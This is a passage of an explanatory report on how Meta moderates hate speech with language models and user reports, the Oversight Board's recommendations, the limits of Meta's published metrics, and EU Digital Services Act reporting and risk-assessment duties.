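Under the January 2025 changes, Meta planned to focus automated detection on illegal and high-severity content and to rely more on users' reports for the rest. The Board warned that this could have uneven consequences across the world, especially in countries in crisis. It could also affect target groups unevenly, since an attack on a small community may never reach anyone willing to report it. Reporting doesn't guarantee a review either. In the Board's migration decision, the Polish post used a derogatory word for Black people. Ten users reported it, but Meta did not prioritize their reports.

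Meta has increasingly used language models to judge posts. In May 2025, the company said that these models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). It was also using them to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. If a model wrongly clears an attack, no human reviewer sees it, and these errors may be more common for attacks on some groups than on others.

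The shift sped up in 2026. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described a plan to use fewer contractors and rely on more advanced AI. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. In a post quoted by RTÉ, Meta said that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" and that people would still review content.

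The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, gave the plan a qualified welcome in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They thought better models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages that Meta has served badly, but warned of built-in biases and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. They urged Meta to audit the models regularly and publish test results across cultures and conflict zones. Those results would still not show differences between target groups within one country.

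### What Meta's published figures measure

Meta has long published figures on hate speech, but the main ones don't include a miss rate or a false positive rate. The best known is the "proactive rate", the share of violating content that Meta finds before a user reports it. For hate speech, it rose from 65% in mid-2019 to 95% in late 2020. The proactive rate differs from recall because it leaves out violations that nobody found. If users post 1,000 hateful comments, of which software finds 190 and users report another 10, the proactive rate is 190 out of 200, or 95%, but the software's recall is 19%.

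"Prevalence" is more informative because it estimates how often people see violating content, including content that Meta missed. In late 2020, about one in every 1,000 comments seen on Facebook was hate speech. However, when Meta stops counting a comparison as a violation, prevalence can fall even if people see the same posts. Meta also publishes how many posts it restores, which reveals only the false alarms that somebody challenged or Meta noticed.

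The Board recommended that Meta publish its internal audits of how accurately people and automated systems enforce the hate speech policy, in a form that allows comparison between languages or regions. At the end of 2025, Meta listed this as "in progress". It had launched a first version of a new system for measuring reviewers' effectiveness and precision, though precision alone would not show how many attacks stay up. Meta promised to share data with the Board as the system matured.

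The Board came closer to asking for a miss rate by target group in a case about a human rights defender in Peru. It wanted Meta to assess each year how often it fails to detect veiled threats against human rights defenders. Meta is considering whether this is feasible, but objects that accuracy is hard to measure when a threat's meaning depends on local context. The same difficulty affects implicit dehumanization, but hardly applies to explicit forms such as comparing people to cockroaches.

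### Duties under the Digital Services Act

European Union law requires platforms to disclose error rates for their automated moderation, but not separately for each target group. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires all but small platforms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

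Breaking results down by language is useful because models often do worse in languages with little training data. But a single figure for German still combines results for attacks on Muslims, women and disabled people. The Act also doesn't give a formula for the error rate. If a platform reports the share of its automated removals that it later reversed, that figure doesn't count missed attacks, so a system that missed every attack on one group could still have a low error rate.

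Meta says its European reports cover account restrictions in each member state, the reasons for them, and government requests to remove content. The reports also count notices from users and from "trusted flaggers", organizations whose notices platforms must prioritize. Meta's description doesn't mention error rates by target group, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require Meta to provide them.

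Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant to unequal treatment. The largest platforms must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems, rules and enforcement affect these risks, and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. They must also assess the risks before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on them, which could include replacing human reviewers with language models.

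These duties apply to unequal treatment in Meta's rules, such as weaker protection for immigrants, and in its moderation system, such as a model's failure to detect attacks on disabled people. Measuring recall and false positive rates for each target group would be a natural way to assess the moderation system, but the Act lets the platform choose the method. The Act also does not require platforms to ban dehumanizing speech that is legal. Some comparisons that Meta now permits may be illegal under a member state's hate speech laws, and users in the EU can ask Meta to remove such posts on that ground.

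The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year and publish the results of their risk assessments, although they may leave out confidential information. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. A researcher could request a random sample of posts, including those left up, with the classifier's decision on each, and independently label the groups they target.
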